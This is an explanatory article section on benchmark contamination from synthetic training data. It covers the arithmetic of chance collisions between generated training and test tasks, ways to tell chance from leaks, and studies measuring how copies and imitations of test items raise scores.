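A new version of a benchmark can also turn old test items into training items. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes generators for the newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which has 1,000 training tasks. RE-ARC already covered 391 of these because they came from the old training set. A coding agent wrote generators for the other 609. Nguyen and Trinh found that 767 of the 1,000 tasks came from the first benchmark. These counts imply that 376 of the 609 were once evaluation tasks. Training on the new generators is legitimate for ARC-AGI-2, but it gives a model practice on the rules of 94% of the old public evaluation set. A score on that set would therefore be weak evidence of how well the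 model handles new rules.

Nguyen and Trinh carried out the most thorough check. An independent auditing program converted their 12,000 basic tasks to canonical forms, so that rotated, reflected or recoloured copies would match, and compared them with 19,721 reference tasks from several years of official ARC files and three earlier synthetic collections. It found no matches. The researchers didn't repeat the full audit when they expanded the collection to 95,993 tasks. A search for matching grids also can't detect an old rule that appears with new grids. To detect one, they would have needed a program for each official task, so that they could compare behaviour as they did within their own collection.

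They also held out 600 of their own rules, with all the tasks that used them, but 457 of those rules later reappeared in a training set they derived from the collection. No pair of grids was repeated, so comparing instances would not have revealed the overlap. Anyone who builds a dataset from the rules therefore has to apply the same split.

Nguyen and Trinh deliberately trained their strongest grid-solving model on ARC-AGI-2's 120 public evaluation tasks, including the answers, so they measured its performance on 120 hidden tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the benchmark's organisers report state-of-the-art scores only on two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. One is "semi-private" and carries some risk of leakage, because the organisers have sent its tasks to companies' models over the internet. The other is fully private. Secrecy makes copying much harder, but it also prevents developers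 from searching their own synthetic data for the hidden tasks. Only the organisers could make that comparison, and they would need access to the training data.

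## How often does random generation reproduce a test item by chance?

A generator can produce a test item even if its developer has never looked at the benchmark, because two random draws sometimes give the same task. A collision is a generated training task that equals a test item by chance. The expected number of collisions is easy to calculate, and a developer can use it to judge whether different random seeds are enough to keep training and test tasks apart, and whether a search has found too many matches to be explained by chance.

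### When every task is equally likely

Suppose a generator can produce N different tasks, all equally likely, and a developer independently draws n training tasks and m test items. One training draw misses a given test item with probability 1 − 1/N. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−n/N) when N is large. The chance that the training data contains the item is therefore:

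P(hit) ≈ 1 − exp(−n/N)

Multiplying this by m gives the expected number of test items hit. The expected number of matching pairs is nm/N, since there are nm pairs of a training task and a test item, and each matches with probability 1/N. The two numbers are almost the same while n is far below N. For larger n, the expected number of matching pairs is higher than the expected number of test items hit, because the training data contains some items several times.

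If an addition problem uses two whole numbers from 0 to 999, there are a million possible ordered pairs. Allowing one more digit in both numbers multiplies that by a hundred. The table shows how many of 2,000 random test items we would expect to find in the training data.

| Numbers with up to | Possible problems | Items hit by 10,000 training draws | Items hit by 1,000,000 training draws |
|---|---|---|---|
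| Two digits | 10,000 | 1,264 | 2,000 |
| Three digits | 1 million | 20 | 1,264 |
| Four digits | 100 million | 0.2 | 20 |
| Five digits | 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.2 |

A developer can expect no collisions if N is much larger than nm. For a million training tasks and 1,000 test items, that means a generator with well over a billion possible tasks.

These counts treat 48 + 76 and 76 + 48 as different problems. If they count as the same, nearly every test item matches two possible draws, and 10,000 training draws reproduce about 40 of the 2,000 three-digit items instead of 20.

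A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to separate the sets explicitly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses 64 training and 64 test problems for each of two-, four- and six-digit addition, and keeps the two sets disjoint. With independent, even draws, the two-digit sets would share about 0.5 problems on average, so explicit separation is useful there. For six digits, the chance of any shared problem is about one in 200 million, and generating the two sets with different random seeds would have worked just as well.

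### Uneven generators

Few generators are this even. If task i has probability pᵢ, two independent draws agree with probability Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared probabilities. As *Succinct Coverage Oracles* (2009), a paper on data structures, points out in a proof, this sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. Any unevenness therefore makes repeats more likely. The effective size of a generator is:

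N_eff = 1 / Σpᵢ²

A generator's effective size is the number of equally likely tasks that would give the same rate of matching pairs. Suppose half of a generator's draws come from 1,000 easy cases and half from a million others. Each easy case has a probability of 0.0005, and together they contribute 0.00025 to the probability that two draws match. The million others add only 0.00000025. The effective size is the reciprocal of the total, about 4,000, although the generator can produce more than a million different tasks.

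With 10,000 training draws and 2,000 test items from this generator, you would expect about 5,000 matching pairs. The training data would contain about 998 of the test items, compared with 20 for an even generator of the same size. Nearly all of these would be easy items, since the training data would contain over 99% of the easy ones and 0.5% of the others.

The effective size gives the right number of matching pairs, but it overstates the number of items hit when n is large. Putting 4,000 into the formula for an even generator gives about 1,840 items instead of 998. The effective size works well for estimating the number of items hit only while n is far below it.

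The training and test tasks may also come from different distributions. If the test generator produces task i with probability qᵢ, the expected number of matching pairs is nm Σpᵢqᵢ. If all N tasks are equally likely to appear in the test, this is nm/N, however uneven the training distribution is. Unevenness raises the expected number of matches only when the tasks that are more likely in training also tend to be more likely in the test.

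In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated two million training questions for each type of mathematics problem and made sure that no test question had a probability above 10⁻⁸. Since the training probabilities pᵢ add up to 1, Σpᵢqᵢ can't be larger than the largest test probability qᵢ. The expected share of test questions that also occur in training is therefore at most 2,000,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 2%. This limit holds even though their training generator deliberately produced some simple questions far more often.

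Saxton and colleagues set the cap by counting the choices that go into a question. If a question contains four whole numbers, each drawn evenly from a set of at least 100, no combination has a probability above 1 in 100⁴, or 10⁻⁸. They preferred this to removing duplicates afterwards because the same question in different words has a different hash. The 2% limit, which they call a guarantee, applies to the average, so a particular test set could have slightly more repeats.

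Developers sometimes deliberately make a generator produce rare cases more often. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes training small models on one to four million questions, 60% of which the developers enriched with rare cases such as 55555 + 44446, where a carried 1 runs through every digit. For six-digit questions, they raised the frequency of one rare case from 0.0001% to 0.6%. About a million of the 10¹² possible six-digit questions are of this kind. Four million training questions would include 24,000 draws from that million and, if the draws were even, would reproduce about 2.4% of any test items of this kind, compared with 0.0004% without the enrichment. The training questions cover very little of the full space, but a tester who wants to know whether the model can carry will pick test items from the enriched cases, where overlap is more likely.

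Training and test sets can overlap even when the number of possible tasks is enormous, if some tasks come up much more often than others. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on about 530 million positions from ten million online games and tested them on positions from 1,000 games played in a different month. They found that 14.7% of the test positions were also in the training data, because games begin from the same position and players favor the same openings. If the positions had been drawn uniformly from all possible positions, practically none would have repeated. On a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%.

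### When nobody knows the probabilities

For a complicated generator, especially a language model that writes tasks, nobody can list the probability of every possible task. A developer can still estimate the effective size of the task space from a sample, for example by generating M tasks and counting the matching pairs. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 tasks give about five billion. If 50 of those pairs match, the effective size is about 100 million, or 1,000 times the size of the sample.

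A second method estimates the overlap directly. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) defines missing mass as the total probability of everything that doesn't appear in a sample. Here, it is the share of fresh draws that would be new to the training data. The standard estimate, called Good-Turing, is the number of tasks that occur exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 90,000 of 100,000 training tasks occur only once, about 90% of fresh draws from the same generator would be new, so about 10% of the items in a test made with that generator would be in the training data.

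However, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator does well for every distribution when error is measured relative to the true value. For a sample of this size, an estimate of 90% is probably accurate to within about a percentage point. But if the training data has nearly exhausted the space, an estimate of 0.01% could be wrong by a large factor, so a developer couldn't rely on it to predict how many unseen items are left.

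### Equivalent tasks

The number of different tasks a generator can make depends on which ones count as the same. There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids. Relabeling the nine digits, swapping certain rows and columns, or reflecting the grid always gives another valid grid, and these changes combine in about 1.2 trillion ways. If grids that differ only by such changes count as one, 5,472,730,538 remain.

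Suppose a developer generates a billion random grids for training and 1,000 for a test. The expected number of literal repeats is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a search for exact copies will find nothing. For equivalents, n/N is about 0.183, so the chance that a given test grid has an equivalent in the training data is 1 − exp(−0.183), or 16.7%, which is about 167 of the 1,000 test grids. The formula assumes that the equivalence classes are equally likely, which is nearly true here because only about 0.005% of grids have symmetries that make their class smaller.

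The test isn't necessarily 16.7% contaminated, because a Sudoku puzzle shows only some of the digits, and two puzzles built from equivalent grids can show different ones. A model that had memorised a grid would also have to recognise the test grid as one of over a trillion equivalent versions, which seems harder than solving the puzzle. By contrast, a model that has learned 48 + 76 can easily use it for 76 + 48. A developer can use canonical forms to count equivalents, but whether a match helps the model depends on how easily it could recognise the equivalence.

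### Three published checks

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports a search for randomly generated test problems in ordinary web text. The researchers tested the model on 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions, among other arithmetic problems. They then searched the training data for these additions and subtractions, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words such as "plus", and found 17 of the additions (0.85%) and two of the subtractions (0.1%).

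The test problems were sampled evenly from all million possible three-digit additions, so scaling up the 17 matches gives an estimate of about 8,500 different additions in the training data in those forms, with a plausible range of 5,000 to 14,000. Memory of these problems can't explain the scores, which were 80.2% for addition and 94.2% for subtraction, even though subtraction had fewer matches. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which is more typical of attempted calculation than of recall.

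The search looked for the numbers only in the order the test gave them. Searching for the reversed order too would probably have roughly doubled the 17 matches. The search also left out the two-digit problems, for which collisions matter much more. Web text with only 10,000 random two-digit additions would contain 63% of the test items. GPT-3's score of 100% on two-digit addition is therefore much weaker evidence of calculation than its 80.2% on three-digit addition.

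DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) calculates the chance of generating a test task again, without searching for matches. The researchers trained agents to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world and to learn the right order by following an expert. The same generator made the training and test tasks from different seeds, so the researchers describe the hold-out as "probabilistic in nature".

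Positions in the simulated world are continuous, so two layouts would practically never be identical. The researchers therefore divided the flat, empty world into 25 blocks. Five spheres can occupy 53,130 sets of blocks, and there are 56 ways to choose five colours out of eight, which gives about three million layouts. They drew at most 50 layouts for training and 12 for the test, so the expected number of matches is 50 × 12 / 3,000,000, or 0.0002. For worlds with obstacles, they counted about 9 × 10²² possible tasks, compared with at most 2,500 training tasks with the same settings as the test.

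The figure of three million is conservative because it ignores which sphere has which colour. Counting rotated and mirrored layouts as equivalent could make it up to eight times smaller, and the generator produces some layouts more often than others. But the effective size would have to be thousands of times smaller before chance matches became a concern. The calculation covers only matching layouts, not whether the training tasks were similar enough to the test items to make the test easy.

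A third check comes from *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025), a benchmark that changes with each run. It uses language models to rewrite programming problems with new settings, such as a bank or a hospital. It has 50 scenarios with 50 contexts each, so every original problem has N = 2,500 variants. The paper presents three theorems about how rarely the system repeats itself, but all three contain errors.

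One theorem concerns the chance that at least two of M generated variants are the same. This is the birthday problem, and the paper gives an upper limit of:

1 − exp(−(M² − M) / 2N)

For 23 people and 365 birthdays, the formula gives 0.500, but the true probability is 0.507. The formula gives a lower limit because the probability of no match is a product of terms of the form 1 − k/N, each of which is smaller than exp(−k/N). An upper limit is (M² − M)/2N, which is 0.693 for the birthdays. The difference between the formula and the true probability hardly matters for a few runs. With ten runs and 2,500 variants, both are about 1.8%.

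The other two theorems contain a more serious error. The paper's appendix proves that the chance that M later variants all differ from the first is at least exp(−M/(N − 1)), but the main text instead gives the lower limit as 1 minus this expression. With 10,000 later variants, the true chance is about 1.8%, while the printed lower limit is about 98%. The theorem about repeating a whole dataset has the same error.

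Even with the correct formula, the main risk is repeating some of a dataset's problems rather than all of them, because training on part of a test is enough to affect a score. HumanEval has 164 problems, and with 2,500 variants of each there are about 10⁵⁵⁷ possible versions, so nobody will generate the same one twice by chance. But if a developer trained on 100 generated versions, a new version would share about six of its 164 problems with the training data. After 2,500 versions, or 410,000 problems, it would share about 104.

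The 2025 survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* proposes two measures that suit this case better. The collision rate is the share of items that two independently generated versions have in common, which here would be 0.04%. "Repeat trials" is the number of versions needed to reproduce every item of an existing one, which would be about 14,200. Both figures assume that the language model picks all contexts equally often. It probably picks some more often than others, which would make repeats of a context more common, although it might word the same context differently each time.

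### Telling chance from a leak

A developer who knows how many matches to expect by chance can use a search for matches to test whether something has gone wrong. When matches are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Suppose a generator with an effective size of a billion produces 100,000 training tasks and 1,000 test items. The expected number of matching pairs is 0.1. Three or more would occur by chance about once in 6,500 attempts, so a developer who finds three should look for another cause.

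When training tasks duplicate test items, shared seeds are an obvious possible cause. A program that starts from the same seed produces the same tasks in the same order, however many tasks it could produce. If the training run uses seeds 0 to 99,999 and the test uses seeds 0 to 999, with one task per seed, the training data contains the whole test.

Choosing seeds at random prevents fewer repeats than you might expect, because many programs use a 32-bit seed, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A million training seeds and 1,000 test seeds chosen at random would share 0.23 values on average, with a 21% chance of sharing at least one. For Sudoku grids generated this way, we would expect over a trillion times as many literal repeats as if every possible grid were equally likely.

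The pattern of the matches can also indicate the cause. Chance collisions mostly involve small or common tasks. Shared seeds produce matches at every level of difficulty, often in long runs in the same order. If somebody copied the items from a file, the solutions and formatting are likely to match as well. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data did not fit the pattern of chance collisions, because larger puzzles were more likely to appear than smaller ones.

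An excess of matches doesn't prove a leak, because the developer may have overestimated the generator's effective size. Anyone who assumed chess positions were evenly distributed would mistake the 14.7% overlap for a massive leak. The safest check is to make several new test sets from the same generator with fresh seeds, count how many of their items occur in the training data, and see whether the real test has more matches.

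### What rejecting matches does to a small space

If the space of possible tasks is large, a developer can delete the few training tasks that match a test item. In a small space, deleting the matches removes much of what the model needs to learn. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes training GPT-2 models on generated arithmetic problems, excluding any pair of numbers that appeared in GPT-3's test for the same operation. Two-digit multiplication has only 10,000 possible pairs, and 2,000 random test problems cover about 1,813 of them, so the rule excluded about 18% of the pairs from training.

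Excluding the test pairs from training was probably worthwhile. The researchers needed only 3,000 training pairs, and drawing them from the whole space would have put about a quarter of the test in the training data. But the share of pairs lost to exclusion rises quickly as the space shrinks. One-digit multiplication has 100 pairs, and excluding a test of 200 random problems would leave only about 13 for training.

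When some tasks appear in the source more often than others, discarding tasks that match test items is most likely to remove the common ones. If Ruoss and colleagues had deleted every test position from their training data, they would have removed the starting position of chess and the most popular openings, leaving the model with no examples of the positions it was most likely to face.

Removing the matches from the test instead may leave a harder set of items. One of GPT-3's test tasks was to restore a word spelled backwards. The matches that the researchers inspected were mostly palindromes and other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak". Removing them made the test harder, and the resulting drop in score wrongly suggested memorisation. Ruoss and colleagues kept the repeated positions in their test to avoid this kind of change to the test.

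### Two scores for two purposes

Chance repeats don't bias a score meant to measure how well the model does on new draws from the same generator, because those draws will repeat training tasks at the same average rate as the test does. The repeats do bias the score if it is used to estimate how well the model does on tasks it has never seen.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million random three-digit additions. About 63% of test items will be in the training data. If the model gets 99% of those right and 70% of the others, its overall score is:

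0.632 × 99% + 0.368 × 70% ≈ 88%

The 88% score estimates how often the model will add two random three-digit numbers correctly, but the 70% score on unseen items is the better measure of whether it has learned to add. A test of 2,000 items would include about 736 unseen ones, enough to measure accuracy on them with a standard error of 1.7 points. The developer should report both scores and the share of repeats.

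Researchers have argued for decades about whether the error rate on unseen items, called off-training-set error, deserves separate attention. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005) showed that it can differ considerably from the error rate on the training data, even in large samples. They also used the missing mass, the probability that a new draw is unseen, to bound the gap between off-training-set error and the ordinary error rate on new draws. If nearly all new draws are unseen, the two must be close.

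*Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) is more sceptical about the relevance of a theorem by David Wolpert, which says that doing well on the training set doesn't guarantee doing well outside it unless you assume something about the function to be learned. The paper argues that the theorem applies only when the training and test distributions don't overlap at all, and that this situation has little relevance to machine learning. That is a fair reason not to treat the ordinary score as worthless, but it is less convincing for benchmarks, because readers often take a benchmark score as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

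A model's score on unseen test items also depends on why the items are unseen. Items that random generation missed by chance are scattered among similar tasks that the model has practised. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) considers a harder case, in which training never samples a whole part of the task space. For example, a model could do well on additions that the generator missed by chance but fail on problems with a carry if training had left out all of them.

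In an uneven generator, the unseen items are also the rarer ones, which are often harder, so a model could score lower on them without having memorised anything. A developer can separate memorisation from difficulty by giving the same items to a model trained without the repeated tasks. If that model's scores on seen and unseen items differ by as much, the gap is probably due to difficulty.

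## How much do copies and close imitations raise benchmark scores?

Researchers measure how much leaked material raises a score by training otherwise identical models with and without it. The measured effects range from zero to more than 80 percentage points, depending largely on how often the material appears in training and how much other training follows.

### Training on a whole test

The largest effects come from training on every item in a test. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword all the items in three benchmarks, and made it try again whenever a filter could still detect the original. They further trained (fine-tuned) finished models from Meta on the rewordings and scored them on the original items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

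| Benchmark | Before | After training on rewordings | After training on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Training on translated test sets raised scores less evenly. Training on a Chinese version of MMLU raised the English score to 80.9%, but training on HumanEval solutions in C raised the Python score to only 48.2%.

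These results are close to a worst case. The training data included a rewording of every MMLU test item, and the models trained on these rewordings 16 times, so the scores can't show whether the models learned anything that would help with other questions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a smaller leak. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. When they instead fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in the six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%, despite having fewer training examples in total. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on AMC 2023, another competition test, stayed at 77.5%.

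A third model, trained on a much larger set of 1.2 million clean examples, did better overall, averaging 61.2%. But the contaminated model beat it on two of the six benchmarks. Someone who saw only those two results might well conclude that the smaller dataset was better.

### How copies fade during pretraining

Test items in pretraining data make up a tiny part of it, and the model may see each one only a few times. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training small models from scratch. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text, some four times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out. They also removed near-duplicate questions so that seeing one wouldn't help with another.

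A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla" ratio), correctly answered 52.1% of held-out questions, 67.6% of questions that appeared four times in its training data, and 95.4% of those that appeared 144 times. For a model half that size, four exposures added 15 percentage points. The researchers estimate from this that a single exposure could add up to three.

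Copies raise scores less when the model trains on more clean data. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a question added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that ratio. In another run, the researchers put all the copies into one early stretch of training. After the model had trained on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of additional clean text, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen.

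The effect of training on test questions also fades in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and trained it on four benchmarks four times each. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that makes the training program shrink all the parameters slightly at every step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an update from step s that directly survives to step t is:

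(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

In the experiments, models forgot the test questions even faster than this formula predicts. The researchers therefore used the formula to estimate forgetting in models they couldn't afford to retrain. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

Forgetting is less reassuring for generated tasks than for old web pages. It depends on new data, and when the researchers cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage from the copies levelled off above zero. Developers also tend to use generated tasks late in training, as with the GPQA paraphrases in Soofi S, when little training remains to erase them. The learning rate is usually low by then, so each factor in the formula is close to 1 and old updates hardly decay, although updates made at that stage are also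 smaller.

### Long answers are harder to memorise

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models with up to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH requires written solutions, whereas a faint memory of the right option may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Up to ten copies had little effect on the share of problems solved, but the share rose sharply at around 100 copies, which for the largest model would be about 2% of its training tokens.

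When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies of the originals it had seen. Scores also fell when models chose tokens with some randomness instead of always picking the most probable one, because one wrong token can lead a model away from a memorised solution. At a common setting for randomness, the score of models that had seen 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models that had seen none.

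Later fine-tuning on MATH's training questions made the test solutions more probable under models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but less probable under models trained on more. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the heavily contaminated models forgot more from the copies than they learned from the new questions.

These models could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so they had very little mathematical skill to build on. A more capable model may learn something from one half of a benchmark that helps with the other half, so these results don't show that copies never teach a model anything general.

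### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and scored it on the original items in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The researchers also tested the model on a control benchmark that measures a related ability. They call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the unseen half but not to related benchmarks.

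The table gives accuracy in percent. Standard errors are about 2–3 points for MuSR, 1.5 for ZebraLogic, and 3–4 for MBPP and HumanEval, the programming control.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (best of three kinds) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
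| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates (paraphrased only) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic duplicates (all three changes) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
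| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. Memorizing particular answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half. The model may have learned how MuSR's stories work, or how Claude reasons through them. A better teacher raised the scores further, which gives some support to the second explanation.

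TrueDetective is a limited control because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and random guessing would give about 24%. As Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can hardly do a test might not improve on it even after learning something useful.

On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates added 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, while semantic duplicates barely helped. Shuffling the clues, swapping subjects (colours for shapes, for example) and paraphrasing the text in combination lowered both scores by more than eight points. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the distance between the altered puzzles and the originals. ZebraLogic is a poor benchmark for the experiment because about half its puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles had already appeared in training. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science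 questions, which have little to do with grid puzzles.

MBPP shows the clearest difference between memorising and learning. Exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, and raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. Each score has an error of 3–4 points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, but varied programming exercises seem to have taught the model some programming.

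### The "natural rate" experiment

These fine-tuning sets consisted largely of benchmark material, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a smaller share of it. From their search of the Olmo 3 data, they estimated that each MBPP problem has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. To match that rate for MuSR, they wrote four semantic duplicates of each of 125 items and substituted these 500 texts for 500 examples in a clean set of 10,000. They then trained three base models on the clean set and on the contaminated one.

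After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on seen items and 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items. For Olmo 3, the gain on unseen items appeared only after the fifth pass and is partly due to a drop in the clean model's score from 57.4% to 51.0%. The result for Qwen3.5-9B is more convincing because the contaminated model was already 12.6 points ahead on unseen items after five passes. Exact copies raised scores about as much as semantic duplicates for the two Qwen models, but added almost nothing on unseen items for Olmo 3.

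This rate is probably too high to call natural. MBPP's exercises are common in public code, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR's long stories. The rate also applies to each item separately, so duplicating 125 items at once makes 5% of the training data resemble one benchmark, whereas the copied ZebraLogic puzzles made up about 0.3% of the researchers' dataset.

Even for MBPP, the duplicate rates for individual problems add up to a total that seems far too high. The earlier experiment used 420 MBPP problems. If each had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, 17% of the training examples would be duplicates of some MBPP problem, unless many examples count as duplicates of several problems at once.

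The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a developer deliberately generates tasks like those in a benchmark. A 5% share is modest for that case. The small TuringSpace model, for instance, was trained on 55,000 puzzles from the same programs that produced its test.

### Imitations that contain no test items

Thankaraj and colleagues studied this kind of data directly. They added synthetic tasks that resemble a benchmark but don't contain its test set, and compared the effect with training on the test itself, using models of several sizes. A higher benchmark score isn't enough to show inflation, since the tasks may have taught the model something. The researchers therefore use a held-out set that tests the same capability, and define an Inflation Score. If B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set, it is:

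Inflation Score = (B − H with the added data) − (B − H without it)

Suppose a model scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set, and the added data raises these scores to 60% and 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, so the Inflation Score is 8. This is also the difference between the 20-point gain on the benchmark and the 12-point gain on the held-out set.

By this measure, the imitations could inflate scores as much as training on the test set did. This conclusion depends on how closely the held-out set matches the benchmark. If the held-out set has longer questions or a different answer format, some ordinary learning will look like inflation.

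The researchers also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. For example, Janet's eggs could become machine parts, some of which fail inspection while the rest sell for $2 each. A model that has learned when to subtract and multiply should solve both versions. Models trained on the imitations did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they relied on features of GSM8K's wording or subject matter. An audit of 46 public models found similar patterns.

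*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a benchmark gain that did not depend on close imitations. The researchers had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generate text without a prompt, then trained it on that text. Its GSM8K score rose for a while before falling back. To test whether accidental imitations of GSM8K had caused the gain, they split the texts by their highest embedding similarity to any GSM8K item, with a cut-off of 0.35. Training on the less similar texts produced almost exactly the same gains as training on the more similar ones.

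The same method did not raise a small Llama model's score on GSM8K. Qwen also gained less from text written by other models than from its own, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that the training brought out abilities the model already had, which would explain why the subject of the text mattered so little.

The two studies are compatible. Alemohammad and colleagues used the same embedding model that Spiesberger and colleagues had used to search the Olmo 3 data, where hardly any texts at the low end of the similarity scale were duplicates. Only a small share of Qwen's texts scored above 0.35, so even the "more similar" group probably contained few close imitations of GSM8K. The experiment shows that a benchmark score can rise without any benchmark-like data, so a gain after training on synthetic text isn't proof of leakage. But the experiment doesn't show that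 a large set of deliberate imitations is harmless.

### Distortion or legitimate learning?

Whether such gains count as distortion depends partly on what the model has learned, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a way to examine this in models whose training data nobody could inspect. They compared 56 base models (models that have been through pretraining only), some from before November 2023 and some from after it, when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to pretraining data. They fitted this equation to the scores:

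accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that their earlier advantage came mostly from better preparation for the tests.

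The newer models scored higher on MMLU because they had become better at choosing between A, B, C and D, not because they had memorised test questions. Their higher scores don't necessarily reflect more knowledge. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options, and the newer models had practically no advantage there. When the researchers rewrote those questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU nearly eliminated their lead on that benchmark.

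Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose this equal practice as a general correction. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an edge at the 1968 Mexico City Olympics. The organisers never banned it, and other athletes took it up. To check the correction, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the practice material, which raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Once every model had trained on it, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

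The correction works well for comparing base models, which people generally adapt before use. It is less useful for judging whether the original advantage was real. Six hundred thousand mathematics problems presumably teach some mathematics as well as exam technique, so equal scores afterwards may mean that the older models caught up in mathematical skill. The correction also requires access to the models' parameters, and people choosing a finished product usually want to know how it performs as sold.

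Some evidence suggests that training on problems based on one benchmark can also improve scores on harder benchmarks. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues) compared ten ways of generating mathematics problems and found that data based on GSM8K and MATH could also improve scores on competition-level benchmarks.

Both sides of the dispute are right about some benchmarks. Practice with lettered options distorts MMLU scores, because readers want them to measure knowledge of subjects like law or biology. The gain on HumanEval after training on MBPP-like exercises looks like ordinary learning. MuSR is harder to classify because nobody has yet paired it with a control that the model can do reasonably well. Judging any of these gains requires checking how much of it also appears on a different test of the ability readers care about, because similarity to the benchmark doesn't settle the question.

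### Safety training that resembles a safety test

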